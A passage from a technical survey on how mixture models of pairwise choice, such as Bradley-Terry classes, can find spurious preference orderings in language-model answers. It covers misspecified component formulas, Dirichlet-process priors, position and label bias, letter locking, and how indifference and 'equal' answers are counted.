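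Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that this is enough for two Bradley-Terry classes and at least five items. Counting the unknowns helps explain the five-item minimum. With five items, there are nine unknowns: four free utilities for each class, plus the first class's share. Five items form ten pairs, so there are ten known choice rates. Four items would give only six choice rates for seven unknowns. Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution, so the researchers wrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations and used algebra software to check that a numerical example with five items had only one solution, apart from swapping the names of the classes. They then used algebraic geometry to extend the result to almost all other values, and induction to extend it to more items.

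One exception to "almost all" matters for interpreting classes. Suppose that 70% of answers follow one set of utilities and 30% follow the same utilities with every sign reversed. On every pair, the choice rates are the same as if 40% of answers followed the original utilities and 60% were coin flips. For a utility gap of 2, both mixtures give 0.65. Pooled choices therefore can't distinguish a minority with opposite preferences from a larger group with no preference. The formula used by Chawla and colleagues would describe these data with a single component and a coin-flip share of 0.6, so it could miss a real second ordering. An exact reversal is unlikely, but the theorem assumes perfectly known choice rates, and with real data even a near reversal would be hard to distinguish from indifference.

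Zhang and colleagues left mixtures of more than two classes to future work, and Fang and colleagues still call Bradley-Terry mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". The Vermont fits allow five components, so they rely on simulations. In one example with five components, the estimated utilities correlated at 0.95 with the true ones. The errors were concentrated in the smallest components, which are the most likely to represent an unusual minority ordering.

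The theorem also assumes that the data come from a mixture of two Bradley-Terry classes. If they do, only one such mixture fits, but a different process could produce the same choice rates. For example, a chooser with one ranking might pick the higher-ranked item 70% of the time, however far apart the two items are. A single Bradley-Terry class can't reproduce this, because if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, it predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. Two classes with very large utility gaps can fit the choices almost perfectly. One has the chooser's ranking and accounts for 70% of the answers, while the other has the reverse ranking and accounts for the remaining 30%, all of which are the chooser's mistakes.

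### When the formula for a class is wrong

Chawla and colleagues' coin-flip term accounts for slips like these, but no formula is exactly right, and small errors matter more as the data grow. Suppose the best single class predicts that A wins 70% of the time, while the true rate is 72% and a second class would correct the error. After 100 answers, the data typically favour the two-class model by odds of only 1.1 to 1. After 10,000 answers, the odds are about 15,000 to 1, before any penalty for the extra parameters.

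In *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved an extreme version of this for a Bayesian analysis, which assigns a probability to each possible number of components and updates it as data arrive. If the assumed shape of the components is even slightly wrong, the probability of any particular number falls to zero as the data grow without limit, and the analysis keeps adding components.

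They illustrated this by fitting bell curves to artificial data. The estimated number of components settled at one when the data came from one bell curve, but kept rising as the sample grew from 50 points to 10,000 when the data came from a single curve with a sharper peak and heavier tails. Replacing 1% of the data from two bell curves with points from such a curve also made the number rise. With measurements of gene activity in mouse brain cells, the analysis found the accepted number of cell types in a sample of 100 cells, and more types with larger samples of up to 3,008 cells.

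The theorem has several conditions:

- The data do not come from any finite mixture of the assumed components, but such mixtures can come as close to the true distribution as one likes, and the analysis gives those close mixtures some probability at the start.
- A small change in a component's parameters makes only a small change in its distribution.
- No two different mixtures produce the same distribution.
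- If a component's parameters run off to extreme values, its distribution becomes either endlessly flat or endlessly concentrated.

Bell curves meet the conditions on the components, but choices between 50 items do not. Pooled answers give at most 1,225 choice rates, one for each pair of items. A mixture of 25 Bradley-Terry classes has 1,249 free parameters, so different mixtures must sometimes produce the same choice rates. The condition on extreme values also fails, because as a utility gap grows without limit, the chance of one choice approaches 1, which is still a valid distribution over two outcomes.

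The first condition hardly ever holds either. No mixture comes close to choice rates that break the triangle inequality. If the rates lie inside the region that mixtures can reach, Carathéodory's theorem in geometry guarantees that some mixture of at most 1,226 classes matches them exactly, so the data are formally a finite mixture. The only exceptions are rates on the edge of the region, for example when the model makes some choice every time.

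With data of this kind, the number of classes therefore can't grow beyond 1,226, but that limit doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether there is one ordering or three. Given enough data, the odds will still favour a second class if it brings the predictions closer to the true rates, whether or not a second ordering exists.

Cai and colleagues also studied analyses that limit the number of components. When the assumed component shape is wrong, the probability tends to concentrate at the limit. In one example, the data came from two sharp-peaked curves, but an analysis that allowed up to six components estimated six. The two Vermont fits with effective counts close to their limit of five resemble this result, but Cai and colleagues' theorem for this case also relies on conditions that pairwise choices do not meet.

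A wrong formula produces an extra class only if another ordering can account for the error. Another ordering can account for slips that happen equally often on every pair, but for little of the random bias that differs from pair to pair. This may be why nine of the Vermont fits have a count close to one.

To check for spurious classes, a researcher can fit the mixture to a tenth of the answers, then a third, then all of them. If the number of classes keeps rising, a wrong formula is a likely reason, although a small real class may also become visible only with more data. The Vermont counts all come from the full data sets.

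### Extra classes from the prior

A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, which sets how plausible each possible mixture is before the data are considered. Chawla and colleagues use a stick-breaking scheme, which is a version of the Dirichlet process prior. This prior can produce too many classes even when the formula for each class is right.

Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, showed how a model can find too many groups. Under a Dirichlet process prior, data typically fall into a few large groups and many very small ones, and the number of groups grows with the data. When they fitted a model with this prior to 250 points from three bell-shaped groups, it tended to add tiny extra groups, while a model with a prior directly on the number of components did not. They cautioned that under either model, the inferred number is meaningful only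 to the extent that the assumed shape of the components is correct.

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, examined how much this matters in samples of ordinary size. With the right formula for each class, the Dirichlet process overcounted groups only to a limited degree. With the wrong formula, the results were often still interpretable, but both kinds of prior could overcount considerably, so the formula matters more than the prior.

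The prior's concentration setting controls the expected number of components. According to Chaumeny and colleagues, other researchers have shown that the overcounting can disappear with enough data if researchers estimate the concentration. Chawla and colleagues kept it fixed. They give an approximate formula for the expected number of components after m comparisons, γ ln(1 + m/γ), where γ is the concentration. Their simulations used γ values of 0.1 and 0.5, for which the formula gives 1.4 and 6.1 components after 100,000 comparisons.

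Tiny components barely affect their effective component count, which gives it some protection. A second component with 1% of the weight raises the count only from 1 to 1.06. Qwen 3.6's count of 1.11 on city populations is about what a second component with 2% of the weight would produce, so the prior could plausibly account for it. Tiny extra components can't explain counts of two or more, which require either several orderings or a systematic error in the formula for a single ordering.

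## How does a preference for the first option or a letter produce extra classes?

A model may choose an option because of its place in the prompt (position bias) or because of the letter or name attached to it (label bias). The Bradley-Terry formula for a single ordering has no term for either bias. If the bias is strong, several orderings can fit the choices better than one, even when the model has only one.

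Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, describe position bias with a formula that Davidson and Beaver published in 1977. It adds a term b to the utility gap when an item comes first and subtracts it when the item comes second. Writing g for the gap u(A) − u(B),

P(A over B, with A first) = σ(g + b)

P(A over B, with A second) = σ(g − b)

A positive b favours the first option and a negative b favours the second. If b is 3 and the items have equal utility, the model picks the first option 95% of the time. If b is still 3 but A's utility is 6 higher than B's, the model picks A at least 95% of the time in either order. The bias therefore affects choices mainly when the utilities are close.

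Recent models behave roughly as a logistic curve with a fixed offset predicts. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models a total of 1.35 million questions about 20 moral dilemmas, and used rating scales to measure how strongly each model favoured one course of action over the other. Changing the form of a yes-or-no question moved the answers most when a model rated the two courses almost equally, and hardly at all when it rated them far apart.

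### One ranking that looks like three

Suppose a model places A above B by 3 and B above C by 3, and b is 3 for every pair. A researcher shows each pair equally often in both orders and pools the answers. The table gives the resulting choice rates, followed by two attempts to fit them.

| Choice | Gap | Winner shown first | Winner shown second | Average | One Bradley-Terry class | Three orderings |
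|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B over C | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the pooled answers, A beats B by odds of about 3 to 1, and B beats C by the same odds. A Bradley-Terry model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that A beats C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. A actually beats C 98% of the time, because the position bias weakens the two comparisons between close options much more than the comparison between A and C, which are further apart.

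A mixture fits the observed rates more closely. If half of the answers follow the order A, B, C, a quarter follow B, A, C, and a quarter follow A, C, B, all without noise, then A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and A always beats C. The last rate is off by 2 points instead of 8. These shares give an effective component count of 2.8, even though the model never ranked B above A or C above B. Almost all of B's wins over A came from prompts that showed B first, where the bias cancelled A's advantage and left the choice to chance.

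The coin-flip term that Chawla and colleagues added to their formula doesn't help here. With a coin-flip share of 20%, a single component that matches the first two rates predicts 86% for A over C, which is further from the true rate than 90%. Coin flips pull every rate towards 50%, including those that should be near 0% or 100%.

Averaging over the two orders preserves the ranking but pulls each rate towards 50%. Cai, Fan and colleagues proved that if b is not zero and the data include all three pairs among some three items, then for almost any set of utilities the averages do not fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. The misfit can be small when b is small. With b at 1 and utility gaps of 1, 1 and 2, the averages are 69%, 69% and 84%, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the first two predicts 83% for the third. A researcher who has recorded the order can avoid the misfit by estimating b along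 with the utilities.

Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers pooled over both orders, so a strong position bias could account for some of its components and some of its success on unseen pairs. But a bias b that is the same on every pair can't explain the intransitivity in the pooled answers, because the average rate still always rises with the utility gap, and the averages therefore obey strong stochastic transitivity. This holds even if b differs between the four versions of the instructions, as long as the utilities are the same in all four.

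### A cycle created by fixing the order

Testing for intransitivity within a single presentation order avoids averaging across orders, but the fixed order can itself create a cycle.

Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 have utilities of 0, 2 and 4, b is again 3, and the researcher always shows the lower-numbered item first. Item 1 beats item 2 with probability σ(−2 + 3), or 0.73, and item 2 beats item 3 with the same probability. Item 1 beats item 3 with probability σ(−4 + 3), or 0.27, so item 3 beats item 1 with probability 0.73. These choices form a cycle, even though the model has one fixed ranking. The cycle disappears when the researcher averages over both orders. Item 3 then beats item 2, and item 2 beats item 1, 63% of the time, while item 3 beats item 1 87% of the time.

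The Vermont study controlled for order by always placing the lower-numbered item first in half of the conditions and second in the other half. Position bias could therefore make the choices within a condition intransitive.

The results are some evidence against a constant position bias. In the example above, showing the higher-numbered item first adds b to every gap in the direction of the true ranking, which never breaks strong stochastic transitivity. The cities are listed from largest to smallest, and the isotopes from longest-lived to shortest-lived. A model that ranked them correctly and favoured one position by a constant amount should therefore be intransitive in only one of the two presentation orders, but Chawla and colleagues found excess intransitivity in both. This argument is weaker for models that misplace many items, because their rankings do not follow the numbering.

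A better check is to test the averages over both orders, where a constant b cannot break the rule. The main test in the Vermont study comes close, because it pools counts from equal numbers of questions in each order, and it found excess intransitivity almost everywhere. Chawla and colleagues also define a version that weights the two orders exactly equally, even if some answers are unusable, but they list results only for the fixed orders. A constant position bias is thus unlikely to explain the intransitivity they found.

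### A bias that differs between pairs

A bias that varies from pair to pair can still distort choice rates after averaging over both orders. In the same ranking as before, A is 3 above B and B is 3 above C. Suppose b is 3 for A and B, 0 for B and C, and 8 for A and C. Averaged over both orders, A then beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. A beats C almost every time when it comes first but only 12% of the time when it comes second. The average is 56%, below the 95% minimum that strong stochastic transitivity requires.

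No mixture of orderings can match these rates exactly, because 0.75 + 0.95 − 0.56 is 1.14, and the triangle inequality requires this total to be at most 1. But a slightly smaller bias would allow an exact match. If b is 6 instead of 8 for A and C, A beats C 75% of the time. All three rates then fit a mixture in which 70% of the answers follow the order A, B, C, 25% follow B, C, A and 5% follow A, C, B. The model always ranks A highest, and A loses almost only when it is listed second, but a researcher might interpret the B, C, A ordering as a minority outlook that puts A last.

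Żatuchin (2026) reports a real case of this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, which reanalyses a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film, and saw each pair in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B chose product descriptions it had written itself only 63% of the time, about 20 percentage points less often than those written by the other models. Order decided 72% of its choices when the description was its own, compared with 26% when another model had written it. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, it picked its own description 83% of the time, and the gap that could look like a preference against its own writing almost disappeared.

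The order of the options can change a model's choices even when its average bias is zero. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which uses automated judges to repeat political science studies, one model leaned towards the second of two statements by 0.036 on the probability scale in one study and towards the first by only 0.003 in another. Yet reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. Random variation explains little of this, because repeating an identical request changed the winner only 1.4% of the time. In the second study, the flips towards the first option and towards the second must have nearly cancelled out.

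This kind of variation distorts the choice rates more than the ranking. Cai, Fan and colleagues simulated judges whose b varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 1, then analysed the data as if each judge had a single b. Agreement with the true ranking fell only from 0.98 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because a mixture model fits the choice rates, it can still find extra classes in data that give nearly the right ranking.

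### Letters that stay with their items

Most prompts label the first option A and the second B. With these labels, a model that prefers the letter A makes the same choices as a model that prefers the first position, so b measures the two biases together. To separate them, a researcher has to vary the letters and positions independently.

A label bias is harder to remove if each letter stays with its item when the order changes, as may have happened in the Vermont study. The bias then adds the same amount to the utility gap in both orders. Suppose the gaps for A over B, B over C and A over C are 1, 1 and 2, and the letters add 1, add 1 and subtract 2. The choice rates become 88%, 88% and 50% in either order, and the 50% is far below the 88% minimum that strong stochastic transitivity requires. If the letters instead change at random from question to question, a label bias averages out as a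 position bias does. The ranking stays intact, but the rates no longer fit the Bradley-Terry curve.

### How often order decides the answer

Laurito and colleagues ran their experiment in January 2025 on models that were already old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Żatuchin examined the 27 runs that recorded which position the model chose and found that order decided 8% to 84% of the items, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. The first option's share of answers ranged from 11% to 92%. If b is constant, a share of 92% requires a b of at least 2.5, so the value of 3 in the examples above is realistic for a strongly biased model. The bias was also unstable. GPT-3.5 chose the first option 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

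Newer models can be heavily biased too when the options are hard to tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose the better of two summaries of a news article. The summaries were about equally long. Each model judged 1,200 pairs in both orders, with the article placed before the summaries in one run and after them in another. When forced to choose, GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position in both orders for about 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for up to 53%. The temperature was zero, so for a model with no other randomness, picking the same position twice means b outweighs the gap.

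Their results also show how much inconsistency can remain without order effects. They looked for cycles in sets of three summaries where a judge had picked the same winner of each pair in both orders. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, compared with 25% for random choices. A single ranking plus a position bias would produce this result. However, only 117 to 365 of the 800 sets qualified, depending on the judge and the layout. The excluded sets contain most of the close comparisons, where cycles are most likely.

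On questions with correct answers, the bias changes the model's accuracy. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer to every multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at A, then at B, then C, then D. The table shows the largest difference in accuracy between any two positions, in percentage points, for some of the models they tested.

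| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Step-by-step reasoning after five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model has by far the largest bias, but size is not the only factor, since Qwen3-235B is more biased than Qwen3-32B when it answers directly. The bias also varies by language. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. These figures probably understate the bias on questions of preference, because a model that knows the correct answer favors it strongly, which leaves less room for bias to change the choice. They also combine position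 and label bias, because option A always came first.

Huang's design separates the effect of order from the effect of labels. With extended reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 33 percentage points less likely to choose an answer when it came first than when it came second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 21 points less likely, although some answers from both models were unusable. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), thirty models chose between a short-term and a long-term option over ten time horizons. In the worst cases, a model made the same choice in both orders less than 10% of the time, so its answer depended almost entirely on position. Some models favoured the first option and others the second. Replacing the labels a and b with x and y made almost no difference to most models at the study's reference horizons, but it mattered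 more at some other horizons.

### Models with little bias

Some recent models follow the content closely. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested nine models. When the options swapped labels, Claude Fable 5 changed its letter and so kept choosing the same value, while other models showed position lock, giving the same letter in both orders. In Huang's study, Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had only small biases of any kind.

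A small measured bias can mean either that b is small or that the gaps are wide. Opus 5's answers switched so sharply from one course of action to the other that few dilemmas were close enough to expose a bias, and Huang considers its case unresolved. Gemini 3 Flash also looked almost unbiased on average, but only three dilemmas were close for it. Its fitted curve had a b of about 0.4 towards the first option and a stronger bias towards the word "no", and these two biases partly hid each other.

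Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, report negligible order effects for 17 models that chose among ten responses to cultural dilemmas. Their threshold for "negligible" is generous, since a model could choose one position 19% of the time, almost twice the expected 10%, and still fall on the borderline. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), human participants and language models chose from lists in random order, and the humans showed more position bias than most of the models.

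### What causes the bias

Causal attention, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, may partly explain position preferences. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier research which found that it favours early positions. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model can favour different positions in different prompts.

In Zarei and colleagues' study, the summary next to the article had the advantage in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. When the article came before the summaries, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second for 1%. When the article came after them, it chose the first for 7% and the second for 26%. Labels can also reverse the direction. Huang found that when the answers were "yes" and "no", the Gemini models favoured the first one printed, and the Claude models with a sizeable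 position bias favoured the last. With other labels, the same model sometimes favoured the opposite position. A value of b therefore describes a model in a particular prompt and may not carry over to another prompt.

Examples in the prompt can add to the bias. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct letters in their five examples may have been unevenly distributed, which could explain why Qwen3-1.7B became so much worse after seeing them. Reasoning usually reduces the bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6's position bias fell from 13 percentage points to 2 at maximum reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was less biased in its thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering. But GPT-5.2's largest gap in English appeared when it reasoned step by step after five examples.

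Zarei and colleagues propose that models fall back on position when they can't tell which option is better. Their comparison gives this little support, because the pairs that a judge decided by position were barely more similar in content than the pairs it judged consistently. They respond that nearly all the summaries were close in quality. Huang's data fit the idea better, since the bias was largest where a model's ratings were nearly tied. But the order-term formula predicts the same pattern without any fallback, because a constant b changes the choice only when the gap is small. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer in larger models but were still present in the leading models of early 2025. They go further than Zarei and colleagues and interpret these effects as a way of expressing indifference.

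## What happens when the model is indifferent or declines to choose?

A forced choice does not allow "either one" or "neither" as an answer, so a model with no preference between two options still has to name one. Sometimes a model writes an objection instead of a letter. Researchers have to decide how to count these responses, and some ways of counting them add a spurious class to a mixture model.

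### Does "always A" mean "no preference"?

Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had no clear preference between two options, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They attribute this to models using one letter as a placeholder when indifferent, much as a person might tick the first box when both answers seem equally good. Averaging over the two orders turns such a pair into an even split, which is a fair way to represent indifference.

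As evidence, they report that fitted utilities predicted unseen choices much better, across a wide range of models, when they averaged over both orders of the options. They also offered GPT-4o a car or $3,000, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and always chose the car when they lowered it to $1,000.

This shows that a model can repeat a letter on some pairs and still have a sensible ranking. It does not show that the letter expresses indifference, because a constant position bias that decides the answer only when the utilities are close would produce both results. The bias may then hide a real preference. If the utility gap is 1 and the bias is 3, the better option wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it wins 55% of the time, compared with 73% without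 the bias.

A researcher who can read the model's scores can recover the hidden gap by averaging log-odds instead of probabilities. In this example the log-odds are 4 in one order and −2 in the other, which average to 1, the true gap. Ten sampled answers are usually too few to estimate the log-odds, because ten "A" answers out of ten are compatible with log-odds of 4 or 10.

Testing more amounts of money would also help. If the car and $3,000 had exactly equal utility, GPT-4o should prefer the car to $2,500. If it answers "A" in both orders for every amount from $2,000 to $4,000, the car can't be equal to all of them, so either a bias is hiding real preferences or the model has no settled way to compare cars with money. Mazeika and colleagues call a pair the model can't settle a preferential gap, but their example has only three amounts.

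### One undecided chooser can look like two classes

Suppose GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders whenever it compares the car with $2,000, $2,500 or $3,000, and always prefers more money to less. After averaging over the two orders, the car wins 50% of the time against each amount, and $3,000 beats $2,500 every time.

No single set of utilities fits these rates. For the car, $2,500 and $3,000, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts the car in the middle. It predicts that $3,000 beats the car 68% of the time, the car beats $2,500 68% of the time, and $3,000 beats $2,500 82% of the time. Two classes of equal size fit the rates perfectly, one ranking the car above all three amounts and the other ranking it below them. A researcher might conclude that the model contains one outlook that favors cars and another that favors money.

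The same rates can violate strong stochastic transitivity. If the model chooses the car over $2,500 slightly more than half the time, and always chooses $2,500 over $2,000, the rule requires it to choose the car over $2,000 every time, but it does so only about half the time. A model that cannot rank one kind of thing against another can therefore fail the transitivity test and also appear to have two orderings.

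If the model is repeating a letter, the researcher can detect this by analyzing the two presentation orders separately. The car wins every time in one order and never in the other, whereas a model that draws one of two preference rankings each time would choose the car about 50% of the time in both. But single answers cannot distinguish that model from one that picks at random between the car and the money.

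### A locked model and a balanced one

Averaging across the two option orders makes a model that ignores the options look like one that weighs them evenly, according to *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. The researchers gave 18 dilemmas to nine models in July 2026. Each dilemma set two values against each other, such as candour against care or tradition against innovation, and no rule settled the matter. The prompts were in Korean and asked for a single letter. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 in each order.

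The researchers used an index to measure how decided a model was. For each dilemma, they took the share of answers that favoured one of the values, doubled its distance from 0.5, and averaged the results over the 18 dilemmas. An index of 1 means that the model always chose the same value within each dilemma, and 0 means that it split evenly in all of them. They called a dilemma locked if the model's more frequent letter was the same in both orders. On one dilemma, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so its choices split 20 to 20 between the two values. Claude Fable 5 chose the same value 93% of the time.

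| Model | Index | Locked dilemmas (of 18) | Share not locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |

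The correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas is −0.986, mostly because of arithmetic. A locked dilemma has a nearly even split, so it adds almost nothing to the index. If 11 of the 18 dilemmas are locked, the average over all 18 can be at most about 7/18, or 0.39. The last column of the table gives this approximate ceiling for each model. Eight of the nine models reach 82% to 100% of it, and DeepSeek slightly exceeds it because its lock was not perfect. Any group of models that are fairly decided on their unlocked dilemmas would show a correlation close to −1. The researchers note this and do not present the correlation as a discovery.

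The unlocked dilemmas alone are more informative. Opus had an index of 0.62 on its seven, and Sonnet had 0.87 on its nine, so their low overall scores do not mean that they had weak preferences on every dilemma.

Some locks are due to chance. If a model flips a fair coin for every answer, the same letter will win the majority in both orders 34% of the time, so about six of the 18 dilemmas will look locked. Chance would not readily produce DeepSeek's 18 locks or Opus's 11, but it could readily produce Sonnet's nine, and the researchers leave Sonnet's case open.

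The averaged counts could help to separate a lock from random choice. Forty coin flips rarely split exactly 20 to 20, so a model that chose at random throughout would have an index of about 0.13. A model that answered "B" 95% of the time, whatever the options were, would have an index of about 0.05. DeepSeek answered "B" 95% of the time, and its index of 0.06 is too low for random choice. In a smaller test with eight questions of taste, such as which colours go together, Opus had an index of 0.03. The researchers could not tell whether this was indifference or a lock. If they again collected 40 answers per question, the split is too even for random choice, and a lock is the more likely explanation.

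### The lock depends on how the researcher reaches the model

The researchers then retested the three most locked models under other conditions. They had first run Opus and Sonnet through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers, and DeepSeek through a program that left it little room to reason. This time they sent requests directly to the developers' APIs, with and without reasoning enabled. DeepSeek has no result for the condition without reasoning because it returns an empty answer when it has no room to reason.

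| Model | Original program: locked share (index) | Direct request: locked share (index) | Direct request, reasoning enabled: locked share (index) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 (0.34) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.22 (0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 (0.48) | 0.28 (0.79) | 0.17 (0.67) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 (0.06) | none | 0.22 (0.63) |

These results count against reading a lock as settled indifference. DeepSeek looked indifferent on all 18 dilemmas in one condition but made clear choices on most of them in another. It may have had no preference until it reasoned its way to one. The data leave this possibility open, and the researchers do not claim that the answers with reasoning are its true values. But the results do show that an even split after averaging is weak evidence of what the same model will choose in another setting.

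Reasoning explains only part of the change. Opus's index rose when the researchers switched from the subscriber program to direct requests, even though reasoning was off in both. Turning reasoning on unlocked only three more dilemmas, and Opus then reasoned before just 18% of its answers. The program's system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's question, may cause some of the locking. When the researchers added a generic system prompt to direct requests, Opus's choice rates moved by 0.17 on average and Sonnet's by 0.13. But the generic prompt did not reproduce the pattern from the subscriber program, whose prompt they could not inspect.

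A lack of reasoning does not always produce a lock either. The newer Claude Opus 5, tested in English, had at most one locked dilemma at any effort setting, including the two lowest, where it never reasoned.

Differences in how a model is accessed can produce a spurious preference class. Opus's choice rates differed by 0.31 on average between the subscriber program and direct requests, and the favoured value changed in four of the 18 dilemmas. If a researcher pooled answers from both, a mixture model could separate them into two orderings that correspond to the two access methods. GPT-5.5's choice rates differed by only 0.008 on average between one program and direct requests, but a third program shifted them by about 0.25.

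### What an "equal" option changes

If models repeat a letter because a forced choice gives them no other way to express indifference, adding an "equal" option should stop the repetition. Zarei and colleagues gave their four judges of news summaries this option. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the verdict depended on the order of the summaries, either because the judge picked the same position twice or because it said "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other.

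Adding the option to answer "equal" was enough on its own to make the judges less consistent in six of the eight combinations of judge and layout. When the article came before the summaries, GPT-5-mini was inconsistent on 27% of pairs without the option and 39% with it. It chose the same position in both orders less often, but on 26% of pairs it answered "equal" in only one order. Stable indifference should not depend on which summary comes first, but across the three judges that used the option regularly, "equal" appeared in both orders for only 404 of the 1,643 pairs where it appeared at all.

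Pairs of summaries that the judges called equal in both orders were more similar in content than pairs for which they named a winner each time. The difference was modest, at 0.38 standard deviations. The difference between pairs that a judge decided by position and pairs that it judged consistently was smaller, at 0.11. An "equal" verdict therefore tracks the similarity of two summaries better than choosing the same position twice does, which counts somewhat against the idea that a repeated position is simply another way to say "equal".

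DeepSeek-V3.1 is a clearer case. It almost never used the "equal" option, but when the article came first, adding the option raised the share of pairs it decided by position from 53% to 70%. Random variation is unlikely to explain the rise, because repeating an identical request in a separate test changed only about 4% of its choices. An option can therefore change the answers even when the model almost never picks it, and a researcher who pools answers collected with and without the option is combining two testing conditions.

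The "equal" option worked better when the judges first wrote an assessment of each summary and then compared the summaries on four separate criteria, such as accuracy and fluency. Together, the option and the written assessments reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65% compared with judging on the same criteria without either. Much of this gain came from verdicts of "equal". The judges chose "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of comparisons and chose the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29%. With written assessments but no "equal" option, they chose the same winner in both orders for 37% to 73%.

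How often a model answers "equal" also depends on its reasoning effort. On identical pairs, GPT-OSS-120b gave this verdict 12.7% of the time at low effort, 5.8% at medium and 2.3% at high, though the researchers ran each setting only once. Using the verdict to measure indifference would have given a different result at each setting.

The researcher then has to decide how to handle the ties. Suppose a model says "equal" 60 times, chooses A 30 times and chooses B 10 times. If each tie counts as half a win for both options, A wins 60% of the time. If the researcher drops the ties, A wins 75%. In a Bradley-Terry model, the first figure corresponds to a utility gap of 0.4 and the second to a gap of 1.1. Both methods rank A first, but they can lead to different preference classes.

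### Declared indifference does not produce neutral choices

An indifferent chooser may still favour one option, because anything else in the prompt can influence the choice. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with imaginary users in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. A prompt might describe a user who either seeks or avoids risk, add that the user has no consistent colour preference, and ask whether the user would pick a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. If the model respects the stated indifference, the user's attitude to risk should not affect its answer.

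When the prompt said the user was indifferent, changing the user's attitude to risk, or to time in a parallel set of questions, still moved the choice probability by more than 0.15 in 38% to 76% of 477 test cases, depending on the model. When the prompt stated a definite preference, such as one for muted colours, this happened in at most 3.6% of cases. The models had read the statement of indifference correctly. On 160 further questions, each put to five models, they reported the user's indifference with a probability of at least 90% in 777 of 800 cases, but their choices still shifted in 515 of those 777.

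This also bears on the claim that models express indifference by repeating a letter. Ren and colleagues measured the shift separately for each order of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would have shown no shift. Most of their models instead chose based on an irrelevant fact. In another test, the researchers told two models that an indifferent user takes whichever option comes first, and the models followed this rule with a probability of only 62% to 83%. However, these tests concern an imaginary user's indifference, and a model might behave differently when it has no preference of its own.

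An irrelevant fact can create two opposite orderings. Even when the prompt said that the user did not care which colour was chosen, the user's attitude to risk moved the log-odds between the colours by roughly 3 to 10, enough to turn an even choice into a nearly certain one. If half the prompts describe a risk-seeker and half a cautious person, the pooled answers may contain one class that prefers vivid colours and another that prefers muted ones.

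Ren and colleagues also added the answers "indifferent" and "not enough information". The average shift in the colour questions then fell from 0.97 to 0.26 for Qwen3-32B but stayed at 0.94 for Gemma-2-27B. For OLMo-2-32B it fell from 0.60 to almost nothing, but on questions that really were about risk, the effect of the user's attitude to risk also fell, to 13% of its size in prompts that did not mention colour preferences. The model may have applied the user's indifference about colour to everything else.

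### How often models refuse, and how programs misread them

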